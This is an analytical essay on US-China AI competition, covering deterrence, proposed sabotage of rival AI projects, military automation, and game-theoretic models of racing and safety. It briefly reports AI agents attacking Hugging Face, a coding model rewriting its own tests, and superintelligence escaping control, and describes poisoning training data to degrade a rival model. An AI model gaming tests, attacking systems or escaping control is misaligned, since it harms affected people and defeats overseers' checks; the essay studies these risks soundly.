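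Nuclear weapons change this calculation. If a nuclear war meant losing 500 points, waiting would be better even for a country that expected to lose everything in dispute. An attack would make sense only if its leaders thought they would otherwise lose something even more valuable, such as the state itself. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines the premise that China would expect an American superintelligence, if no other country had anything similar, either to remove the Party from power or to end China's status as a great power. American leaders could fear the same from a Chinese superintelligence.

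Governments have considered preventive attacks more often than they have carried them out. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. In the early 1960s, American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but did not act, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. However, Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They think leaders might take that risk again if the alternative were a rival with a decisive advantage.

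How frightened a government should be depends on what a superintelligence could do for its owner. Delaney sees a less than 10 per cent chance that a single country's superintelligence would give it a decisive advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner is much more worried. In LawAI's summary of his view, superintelligent AIs could use sensors to find an enemy's nuclear weapons and billions of tiny drones to disable them. LawAI is unsure about this, since nuclear arsenals might turn out to be quite resistant.

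### Would nuclear deterrence survive?

Fearon gives the most detailed case that a Chinese AGI would destabilise relations between states, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). To escape the threat of retaliation, a country with an AGI would have to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons in a single strike, or stop nearly all the weapons that the rival launched. He thinks both are unlikely unless AGI makes it possible to control people's minds.

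A disarming strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the strike. If it depended on 1,000 steps that each worked 99.9 per cent of the time, the chance that they all worked would be only about 37 per cent. A real plan would have backups for some steps, but its planners could not be confident that they had estimated the odds correctly.

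The defender could also make an attack harder by building decoys, cutting its command systems off from outside networks and choosing its movements at random, so that even a superintelligence couldn't predict them. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, China could put missile submarines in Qinghai Lake. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled into a port. Fearon draws a comparison with North Korea, which has 7 per cent of the American population and a tiny economy, but whose nuclear weapons make an invasion far too dangerous. Similarly, an AGI that made China enormously rich would not let it safely invade a nuclear-armed country.

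This is a strong argument against the idea that whoever gets AGI first will rule the world. It is less reassuring about the years before countermeasures are ready. China has far fewer warheads than the United States, so it might feel exposed during that time if the Americans got AGI first. Some of the countermeasures are also frightening. Bombs hidden in foreign ports would preserve deterrence, but one could explode by accident. Fearon accepts that restoring deterrence could bring new dangers.

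Leaders will also act on what they believe an AGI can do, whether or not they are right, as Karl Mueller argues in another chapter of the same volume. They may struggle to get good advice. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, told 80,000 Hours that AI specialists are not experts on nuclear deterrence and nuclear specialists are not necessarily up to date on AI.

Fearon thinks a planned nuclear attack out of the blue is unlikely, and he is probably right. He worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears the other is about to fire.

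### Deterrence by sabotage

If states will fear each other's AI projects anyway, that fear might keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that comes too close. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt used to run Google and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

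A state would begin by spying on the rival project. It might then sabotage it secretly, for example by bribing an employee to tamper with the training data or by hacking the computers so that the finished model performed badly. If that failed, it could openly launch a cyberattack on the data centre's cooling or power supply. Bombing the data centre would come later, and threatening targets unrelated to AI would come last.

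The proposal applies whether an AGI obeys the Party or nobody, because either kind could threaten other countries' survival. Hendrycks and colleagues think states are already in this situation by default, since AI projects are easy to sabotage and hard to protect. Building a huge data centre underground could take three to five times as long, and hackers and disloyal employees could still get in.

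They also suggest that states keep the arrangement stable by telling each other which actions would provoke which responses, building large data centres away from cities, and allowing inspections so that nobody attacks a data centre that is only running a chatbot. To protect commercial secrets, an AI could carry out the inspections and report only whether the site was following the rules.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that deterrence of this kind is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and can sabotage it. The first condition may be harder to meet. DeepSeek plans to have its models help build their successors, and over years that help could grow from ordinary coding into research done almost without people. American spies might know all about this work and still disagree about when it had become dangerous enough to attack.

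The same work lists precedents, including American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's programme, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, and the Allies were already at war with Germany. North Korea had nuclear weapons, but it kept its programme. None of these cases shows that a state could repeatedly sabotage a great power's most valuable industry without starting a war.

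Secret sabotage is also an odd basis for deterrence. Training runs often go wrong by themselves, which Hendrycks and colleagues see as useful cover for an attacker. But if DeepSeek's engineers blamed a failed run on a software bug, they would just try again, so the sabotage would delay them without deterring them. Tampering could even make things worse, because the attacker can't be sure it will produce a weak model rather than a capable one with strange goals.

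Escalation is the most serious worry. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that better security could eventually make secret sabotage and cyberattacks useless. States could then stop a project only by threatening to bomb it, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues' recommendation to protect the most advanced models from theft by terrorists and other rogue actors adds to this problem, because the same protection would make it harder for a rival government to spy on a project or sabotage it quietly.

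The proposal describes a danger more convincingly than it sets out a plan for peace. A government that openly tried to build a superintelligence and dominate the world would probably face sabotage. Whether the threat of sabotage would prevent the attempt or start a war would depend on inspections and agreed limits, which China and the United States do not have.

### When neither side can measure the other

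Governments can count missiles, tanks and data centres from satellites, but counting data centres shows only roughly what the AI inside can do. Estimates of how far Kimi K3 lagged behind American models differed by months even though the model is public, and a secret military system would be much harder to judge.

If each country in the dispute over 100 points believes its AI gives it a 75 per cent chance of winning, each expects 55 points from fighting, after subtracting 20 for losses from the war. They can't both get 55 of the 100 points, so no settlement would be acceptable to both. At least one country is greatly overestimating its chances, but they may find out which only by fighting.

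They could try to correct the mistake by showing each other their capabilities. But if China revealed that its AI had found a way into an American command network, the Americans would fix the vulnerability and China would lose the advantage. A country with a real advantage may therefore be unable to prove it, which allows a country without one to bluff. Rendall and colleagues add that a country could enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems.

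Sarah Kreps, in the volume that includes Fearon's chapter, thinks a long period of uncertainty before AGI is more dangerous than AGI itself. She suggests that a faster and more open race could be safer because it would reduce uncertainty for everyone. That may be true if the race is open, but governments that think they are racing usually become more secretive, and hurrying could also mean less work on safety.

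Uncertainty can discourage war. Fearon points out that a general who suspects that hackers are inside his own systems may not trust them enough to begin a complicated attack. This deterrent effect is strongest when both sides have similar doubts. If only one side knows that its rival's systems are compromised, it has a reason to attack before the rival repairs them.

States could also misjudge who is responsible for an attack. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has spoken of "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Anyone can download the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. If a criminal group used it to shut down an American power grid during a crisis, officials would have to decide quickly whether Beijing had ordered the attack.

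### Leaving decisions to machines

In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He correctly judged that it was a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles.

AI could leave people in Petrov's position with even less time to judge whether a warning is real. If one side's AI can spot a threat and choose a response in seconds, the other side may fear that its weapons will be destroyed while its officers are still deciding what to do. It may let its own AI act without waiting for them. Each government would be reacting sensibly to the other, but the two systems could turn a misread radar signal into a battle before either leader heard about it.

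Rendall and colleagues accept that AI might also make calmer decisions than frightened people do. But an AI short of superintelligence could miss things that people understand intuitively, and an enemy might trick it with false data. Officers who had seen it give good advice in a hundred exercises might follow it in a real crisis without asking why. Automation could also appeal to a weaker nuclear state that is losing ground. The Soviet Union built a system called "dead hand" to help ensure retaliation if an attack killed its leaders.

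Chinese military writing gives some reason for concern. In 2017, Xi told the Party congress to speed up the "intelligentisation" (智能化) of the armed forces, the use of AI throughout weapons, intelligence and command. China's 2019 defence white paper said intelligent warfare was on the horizon. Chen Hanghui, of the army's command college in Nanjing, had already written about a battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat becomes too fast for human minds, so machines must make most decisions.

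These texts show that Chinese officers think faster decisions will win wars and that the leadership wants them to prepare, but not that the army has such systems in service or has a plan to use AGI. Sam Bresnick, of Georgetown University, reviewed dozens of Chinese-language articles on AI and warfare and found many worries about poor data, weak networks and systems that commanders could not trust. The Party also has a reason to limit automation, because it insists on commanding the army itself.

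The American armed forces want much the same technology. In 2023, the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of autonomous weapons within two years, mainly because of China. Officers in each country can cite the other's plans as a reason to automate.

In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said that Xi and President Donald Trump went further in Shenzhen in November 2026, agreeing that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". This is useful, but he didn't explain what counts as major or how either country could check that the other was complying. A requirement for human involvement could also be met by an officer who has only ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation.

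### Taiwan

Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, including most of those in American AI data centres. China claims the island and has never ruled out taking it by force, and the United States might defend it. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

Taiwan's chips could give Beijing a new reason to blockade the island. American export controls already deny China the best of these chips, so stopping production would hurt American AI companies more than Chinese ones. A Chinese government that feared an American AGI could use a blockade to slow its development without attacking American data centres. Bessent told CNBC that Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because China wants to build its own. If China succeeds, it will have less to lose from a blockade.

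A blockade would still be very risky for China. It would damage China's economy and could bring in the American navy, and the United States would keep the chips it already had. China's claim to Taiwan is also much older than AI, and its leaders are unlikely to go to war over chips alone. The more plausible danger is that a crisis begins for another reason and fear of falling behind in AI makes both governments less willing to back down.

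A Chinese AGI might also make an invasion look easier. Fearon thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific early in a war. But he expects AI to favour defenders overall, because an attacker has to cross open ground or water while the defender's weapons become more accurate.

### What the Party would do with decisive power

How dangerous a controllable Chinese AGI would be depends partly on what the Party wants. One view is that the Party would use a decisive advantage to dominate other countries. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a country with the only superintelligence to the Spanish conquerors facing the Aztecs. In *The Long Game* (2021), Rush Doshi, who later worked on China policy in the Biden White House, used Party texts to argue that China has a long-term strategy to displace the American-led order.

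China's record gives other governments reason to doubt its promises. In 2015, Xi said at the White House that China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, but China later put missiles there. Beijing had also promised Hong Kong a high degree of autonomy until 2047, but in 2020 it imposed a security law on the city and crushed the opposition.

Others think Americans wrongly attribute plans for world domination to China, whose aims are narrower. The political scientists David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan studied about 12,000 Chinese articles and hundreds of Xi's speeches, and concluded in 2025 that China mainly cares about its borders, sovereignty and regime stability. On AI, Rendall and colleagues find that China is not obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, at least in public. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who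 says that people associated with the United States have constructed almost all of the story that China is racing for lasting dominance. Some of them work for technology companies that would benefit from lighter regulation.

There is fairly good evidence that the Party has narrower aims today, but this is little guide to what it would want if it could have much more, because states often want more as they become stronger. The narrower aims also include control of Taiwan, and pursuing that alone could start a major war.

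Chinese officials can make the same argument about the United States, citing the congressional commission's call for an AGI Manhattan Project and the Trump administration's stated aim of "global AI dominance". Since American companies are ahead, China is currently more likely to be the country that fears being too late. Hendrycks and colleagues expect an American Manhattan Project for AGI to cause extreme escalation, because China would not wait for it to succeed.

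### The September 2026 summit

China and the United States have begun to talk about some of these risks. Officials held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026 during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then visited Washington, and on 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The leaders also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports, but they did not agree to slow AI development.

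*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical statements from the two governments. The White House calls the technology "Super Intelligence", its name for all AI, while Beijing calls it AI. The White House promised the next exchange "by November" and Beijing "in November".

An incident channel could help most with misjudgement. If a Chinese company's agents broke into an American hospital by accident, Beijing could quickly say that it had not ordered an attack. But Beijing would first have to know about the break-in, and Washington would have to believe the message. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI did not know about it. Bessent said that the US-China talks would cover ways of testing AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are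 Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to address AI's security risks together and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain it. It is unclear whether the dialogue has met since September. A Caixin column by Gilad Abiri, published five days after the Shenzhen meeting, had a caption that still described the next session as due in November, and neither government appears to have announced that the session took place. The two leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

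## What formal models say about racing and safety

Developers who fear losing a race may skip safety work to get ahead, even when all of them understand the danger. Researchers have used game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, to study when this happens. They usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody could do better by changing only their own. Most of the numbers in these models are invented, so the models can't be used to estimate how likely a disaster is. But they are useful for checking whether a conclusion follows from its assumptions, including the conclusion that the Party's fear of losing control would make a race safer.

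### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out the best-known model. In it, several teams are trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

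Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins as long as the AI is safe, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, they know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by a margin *D*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing. To overtake, the trailing team must make up the margin by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*. Overtaking is therefore worth about *s* − *D* to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). It is indifferent between the two when

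*s* − *D* = *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* = *D*/*e*.

This is the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken by the trailing team. If *D* is larger than *e*, the leader can be completely safe. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. The trailing team never wins, but the leader cuts its precautions because it could otherwise be overtaken.

With a margin of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader can sustain a safety level of only 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. With the same margin and an enmity of 0.5, the chance is 40 per cent. If the enmity is 1 but the margin is only 0.1, the chance is 90 per cent.

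The margin is the leader's head start divided by the time a team could save by dropping all its precautions. A three-month lead is a margin of 0.3 if dropping them would save ten months, but 0.05 if it would save five years. Nobody knows how much time it would really save, so we can't work out the margin between American and Chinese companies from the number of months between their models.

### What the teams know about each other

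Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability, and teams that don't know even that. A company could be in the last group if it knew its budget and staff but not how hard AGI is to build. The table shows the chance of disaster from their formulas when enmity is 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
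|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, the race is more dangerous when the teams know more. When two teams know nothing, each has an even chance of winning. Cutting safety slightly would make a team a little more likely to win, but it would also make its AI more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway. With these numbers the two effects cancel out, so both teams can stay completely safe. When the teams know each other's capabilities, they also know when the race is close, and three times out of four it is close enough for the leader to cut its precautions.

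More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because the second-best of five teams is likely to be close behind the best. Both results have exceptions. If enmity is low and capability matters little, the race can be safer when teams know everyone's capability than when they know only their own. If capability matters a great deal and teams know only their own, adding teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and the winner of a large field is rarely weak.

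Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that secrecy makes restraint harder, which is a reason for China and the United States not to keep their AI projects secret. In their model, two firms can speed up or stop at any time while safety research advances steadily. A disaster would end both firms' profits, and it becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of the safety research. A firm may hold back if it knows that its rival would see it speeding up and respond. If it can hide its progress for a while, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it is more tempted to speed up.

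Teams in the older model choose once and can't react to each other. Governments would probably have months or years to react, so I think Fudenberg and Koh's result is the better guide on secrecy. They wrote about firms, but they think their results might also apply to the United States and China. They also find that racing is the only stable outcome when the risk of disaster is low, restraint is the only stable outcome when it is high, and either can be stable when it is in between.

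### Adding the Party's fear of losing control

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team with an enmity of 1 has nothing to lose by taking risks, because it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. But the Party might think losing control of an AGI would be much worse than an American success. Their paper doesn't cover this case, so what follows extends their model and is not one of their results.

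Suppose a disaster costs the trailing side *d*, so that it is worth −*d* instead of 0. The trailing side now gets *s* − *D* − *d*(1 − *s* + *D*) if it overtakes, and *s*(1 − *e*) − *d*(1 − *s*) if it doesn't. Setting these equal gives

*s* = *D*(1 + *d*)/*e*.

If *D* is 0.3 and *e* and *d* are both 1, the leader can adopt a safety level of 0.6. The chance of disaster is then 40 per cent, down from 70 per cent when *d* was 0.

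The trailing side faces some risk of disaster whoever wins, so that part of the cost cancels out when it decides whether to overtake. Only the extra risk from overtaking matters, and it arises because the trailing side can catch up only by being less safe than the leader. The more the trailing side fears a disaster, the less willing it is to take that risk, and the more precautions the leader can take without losing. Raising *d* from 0 to 1 has exactly the same effect as halving enmity, because the rival's success looks less terrible when compared with a worse outcome.

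American companies are ahead, so China is the trailing side, and in this model the Party's fear makes an American AGI safer. The leader's own fear has no effect, because the leader already takes every precaution it can without losing its lead. If a Chinese company took the lead, only American fear would affect safety. This differs from the usual party-control argument, in which the Party's fear makes China's own AGI safer.

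Fear also helps less in a close race. With a margin of 0.1, an enmity of 1 and a *d* of 1, the chance of disaster is still 80 per cent. The leader could be completely safe only if *d* were at least 9.

A more serious problem is that the Party might fear an American AGI as much as a disaster. It would if it cared only about staying in power and expected an American AGI to end its rule. Then *e* equals 1 + *d*, the two cancel, and the chance of disaster with a margin of 0.3 is again 70 per cent, however large *d* is. The Party's fear of disaster makes the race safer only to the extent that it thinks a disaster would be worse than losing to the United States.

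Even then, the leader in the race has to know that the Party is afraid. An American company that thought the Party was reckless would cut its safety level to 0.3 to stay ahead, even if the Party would never have tried to overtake it at 0.6. If Rendall and colleagues are right that China is not yet racing to superintelligence, that does little for safety as long as Americans believe it is. Xi's public warnings about loss of control might help persuade them otherwise, though they could also dismiss the warnings as diplomacy.

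Fear of disaster would restrain the Party only if it knew how careful the Americans were and accepted that a rushed Chinese AGI would be more dangerous than theirs. If it thought Chinese engineers could work faster and still build a safer AGI, that fear would be a reason to overtake the Americans.

### When fear doesn't slow anyone down

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that fear of a shared disaster may not slow a race at all. In the model, two rivals each decide whether to deploy an AGI. The first to deploy takes the whole prize if the AGI works, and both suffer equally if it doesn't.

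Suppose a side gains 10 if it deploys an AGI that works, loses 1 by deploying at all, and loses 20 if either side's AGI causes a disaster. Any AGI is equally likely to work or to cause a disaster. A side that deploys expects to lose 6, since it has half a chance of gaining 10, half a chance of losing 20, and a certain loss of 1. If it lets its rival deploy instead, it expects to lose 10. It therefore deploys, even though it expects to be worse off than if AGI didn't exist. If a disaster means a loss of 40, a side expects to lose 16 by deploying and 20 by letting its rival deploy, so deploying is still better by 4. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of cases in which a rational player deploys at an expected loss. This region gets larger as the disaster gets worse.

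This depends heavily on the assumption that the rival will deploy if you don't. If neither side deployed, neither would lose anything. Tan defends the assumption by saying that the race is already under way, but the assumption rules out an agreement to stop, which a frightened government would presumably want.

Tan's basic model also assumes that both AGIs are equally safe. In the extension, the trailing side has to be less safe than the leader to overtake it, so fear of disaster discourages it from trying. Tan considers unequal safety too. If a side thinks its own AGI has a 60 per cent chance of working and its rival's only 50 per cent, and a disaster means a loss of 20, the extra safety is worth another 2 to it, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". The more such a side fears disaster, the more it wants to deploy first.

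The Chinese and US governments could each easily believe that they would build AGI more safely than the other. The Party's fear of a misaligned AGI might then lead it to build AGI sooner.

### A prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust

People who want the United States to race often think the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* illustrates their view with an example. If both countries hold back, each gets a payoff of 3, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Both therefore race, although each would do better if both held back.

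*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), shows that whether this is right depends on how large the shared danger is. In its model, two identical countries each choose between a normal pace and a faster one with less attention to safety. Exactly one of them will build AGI, and it gets a benefit *A* while the other gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of building it. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger.

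A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) in expected benefits. If this is more than the shared cost, *c*, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, each country prefers to keep to the normal pace as long as the other does. Suppose AGI is worth 10 to the first country to build it (*A*) and 2 to the second (*B*), and a cautious country has a 20 per cent chance (*x*) of beating one that accelerates. Accelerating alone then gains 2.4. If the shared cost is 1, both countries accelerate. If it is 4, neither has a reason to accelerate while the other holds back.

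The two countries could still end up racing. Once one accelerates, both suffer the full harm, so the other might as well accelerate too. Abraham and colleagues also model the race over many rounds, and find that restraint is easier to sustain when AGI seems distant and slower progress brings large benefits in the meantime. Each country can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other cheats, but the threat works only if cheating is detectable.

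In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept two assumptions commonly used to argue for racing, that the first country to build a superintelligence gets a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this and care most about survival. They argue that these assumptions make a race extremely dangerous. A rival might attack before the project was finished. An AI that could defeat every army would be catastrophic if it escaped control, and it would probably have improved too quickly for anyone to learn to control it. Even if it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could use it to overthrow their own country's democracy. They conclude that each country should prefer that nobody builds one, and should race only if it expects the other to.

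One of their examples shows how easily this can fail. The United States builds a superintelligence despite a 10 per cent risk of losing control of it, because it sees a 20 per cent risk that China will otherwise build one and considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. An agreement would change that decision only if it reduced the risk of China building one to less than 10 per cent.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, calculates how likely a disaster must be before both sides can hold back. The threshold depends on how bad a disaster would be compared with how good winning would be. If the two are equally large, there must be at least a 50 per cent chance that the winner will lose control of its AI. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 per cent chance is enough. The harm of losing to the rival does not affect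 the threshold, because a country that breaks an agreement while its rival keeps it is in no danger of losing. But a country that expects its rival to cheat will care very much about losing.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) starts from Armstrong and colleagues' model and, like the extension, allows the harm from a disaster to exceed the value of winning. Each country can either pause, which makes it completely safe, or race, which carries a 15 per cent risk of disaster if it wins. In one winner-takes-all case with two equally capable countries, the paper's formulas imply that both will race if the harm from a disaster is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. If the harm is more than about 8.9 times that value, each will pause whatever the other does. Between those two thresholds, each will pause only if it trusts the other to do the same.

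When countries have unequal capabilities, one may pause while the other races. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both behaved alike, and a disaster is twice as bad as winning is good. The leader then pauses, but the trailing country races, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. In the extension, the leader would respond by becoming slightly less safe, but in this model it can only pause or race. A country that pauses can still win, so "pausing" is closer to a slow and careful project than to a ban.

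Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also found that adding shared risks such as misalignment could make cooperation between China and the United States possible. Without those risks, new weapons, repeated rounds and the option of striking first all made the rivalry worse. Abraham and colleagues found that repeated rounds could help, so the effect of repetition depends on the details of the game.

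### How the real race differs

Most of these models treat each country as a single player. But the Party may fear losing control much more than DeepSeek does, and Chinese companies compete with each other as well as with Americans. The leading American company's closest rival is probably also American. If all teams feel the same enmity, as Armstrong and colleagues assume, and know each other's capabilities, only the gap between the top two matters. The Party's fear would then make no difference to the leader until a Chinese company reached second place.

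*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the companies themselves. In the model, three competing companies take 18 months to get from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule that served their joint interests, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4 per cent instead of 75 per cent. These figures are illustrative, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from someone else's scenario.

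Gan finds that one company achieves far less by slowing down alone than a rule for every company would, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. If Beijing restrained DeepSeek, for example, the other companies might not slow down much. Gan also finds that companies would slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published every discovery immediately, since none could get ahead. Chinese companies often publish their models' weights, but that reveals much less than publishing every discovery would, and the leading American companies keep their best models closed.

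The race may not have a single finish line either. Companies release better models every few months, so people might not agree on which was the first AGI. If a company that was a few months late still got most of the benefits, losing would be less frightening and everyone could be more careful. AI can also do harm before anyone builds AGI, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. An accident like that might persuade governments to slow down, though Tan thinks even a much larger one would not stop a winner-takes-all race.

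Safety work doesn't always slow a company down. A coding model that rewrites its own tests is a bad product, so fixing the problem makes the model safer and easier to sell. Abraham and colleagues add that a company that rushes might cause small accidents, and that the public reaction could slow it down. But a search for hidden goals can take months and find nothing, so the assumption that safety slows development is fairly realistic for the checks that matter most for misalignment.

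Armstrong and colleagues also assume that the losing team never builds an AI, so only the winner's safety matters. The model therefore leaves out the danger of a misaligned Chinese AGI for as long as American companies lead. The online essay makes a similar assumption, on the grounds that the first superintelligence could defeat any later one or prevent anyone from building it. Roussel and colleagues accept that a loser might still build an AI.

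If a Chinese company built an AGI some months after an American company did, and the American AGI could not protect people from the Chinese one, both would have to be safe. If the American AGI had a 90 per cent chance of being safe and the Chinese one had an independent 70 per cent chance, the chance that both were safe would be 63 per cent. The Chinese company might take more care once it had lost the race, or less if the Party was desperate to catch up.

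## Whether an American lead makes a misaligned Chinese AGI less likely

Many American officials and AI executives think the best protection against a dangerous Chinese AGI is for the United States to stay well ahead. But trying to stay ahead might frighten China's leaders into taking risks they would otherwise avoid. The argument that party control would prevent a dangerous AGI assumes that foreign competition would not have this effect.

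Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for an American lead in June 2024. As Rendall and colleagues quote him, a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it to get safety right, for example by doing extra alignment work while AI was rapidly improving itself. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China a deal. Under his terms, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), Washington would leave China's government alone and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept safety rules and limits on who may build it.

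Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, holds a more cautious version of this view. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast coming changes* describes a January 2026 essay in which he wrote that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. By September, he wanted American companies to slow down but still wanted to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible", according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026).

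Neither man sets out the lead argument step by step, but it needs four premises:

1. A lead over China gives American companies time for safety work.
2. They would use the time for that.
3. The United States could then bring China into a safe arrangement, or stop its AGI projects.
4. Trying to get the lead does not make China less careful.

### How much time a lead buys

If American companies stopped improving their models today, Chinese companies would probably match them within a year. scaling01's projections in July suggested nine to 11 months for general ability, and Moonshot has caught up faster in hacking. The Americans could make a lead last longer by slowing down instead of stopping. With a nine-month lead, they could work at half speed for 18 months before China caught up. They would make nine months' progress in that time, so they would gain the same nine months for safety as they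 would by stopping.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The present American lead is too short to provide even one extra year.

Racing to get a lead can also leave companies less time to learn how to control their models. Suppose American companies would take four years to reach AGI at a normal pace, or two if they raced. At the normal pace, they would spend 12 months on the last quarter of the work, when their models were most like the AGI they would have to control. In a race, they would spend six. A six-month pause just before AGI would make up for the time lost at that stage, but not for the 18 months lost earlier. *Against racing to AGI*, by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, makes the general point that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn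 from each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

The best reply is that the earlier months are worth much less than the later ones. Amodei says that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time could barely act as agents or deceive anyone. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are much better subjects, and they can do some of the alignment research themselves. This is a good reason to save time for the end, but in the example racing saved none. Racing would help only if China were going to hurry regardless of what the Americans did.

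Max Tegmark would object that a lead of a few months makes little difference, since he thinks people are much closer to building AGI than to controlling it. If the safety work needs another ten years, a nine-month lead will hardly help. A short lead helps most if the work is nearly finished, and nobody knows whether it is.

### Whether American companies would spend the lead on safety

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which AI development is safe as long as the most capable AI system stays below the level that its developers know how to control. Tests can show developers that they are about to cross that level, but the warning is useless unless they are willing to stop. Much of today's safety research consists of producing such warnings, so a race makes that research less valuable by making developers less willing to stop.

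The leading companies have a poor record on pausing development. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause by itself if its models became too dangerous. It has concluded that a meaningful pause would need several well-funded laboratories in several countries to agree, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*. That may well be true, but the argument for an American lead assumes that the leader can slow down without waiting for others to agree.

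OpenAI promised in 2023 to spend a fifth of the computing power it had secured on controlling superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* notes that the company disbanded the team responsible for this work in 2024 and reportedly never kept the promise.

Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said neither company was acting responsibly. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) also quotes the researcher Evan Hubinger, who believed Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

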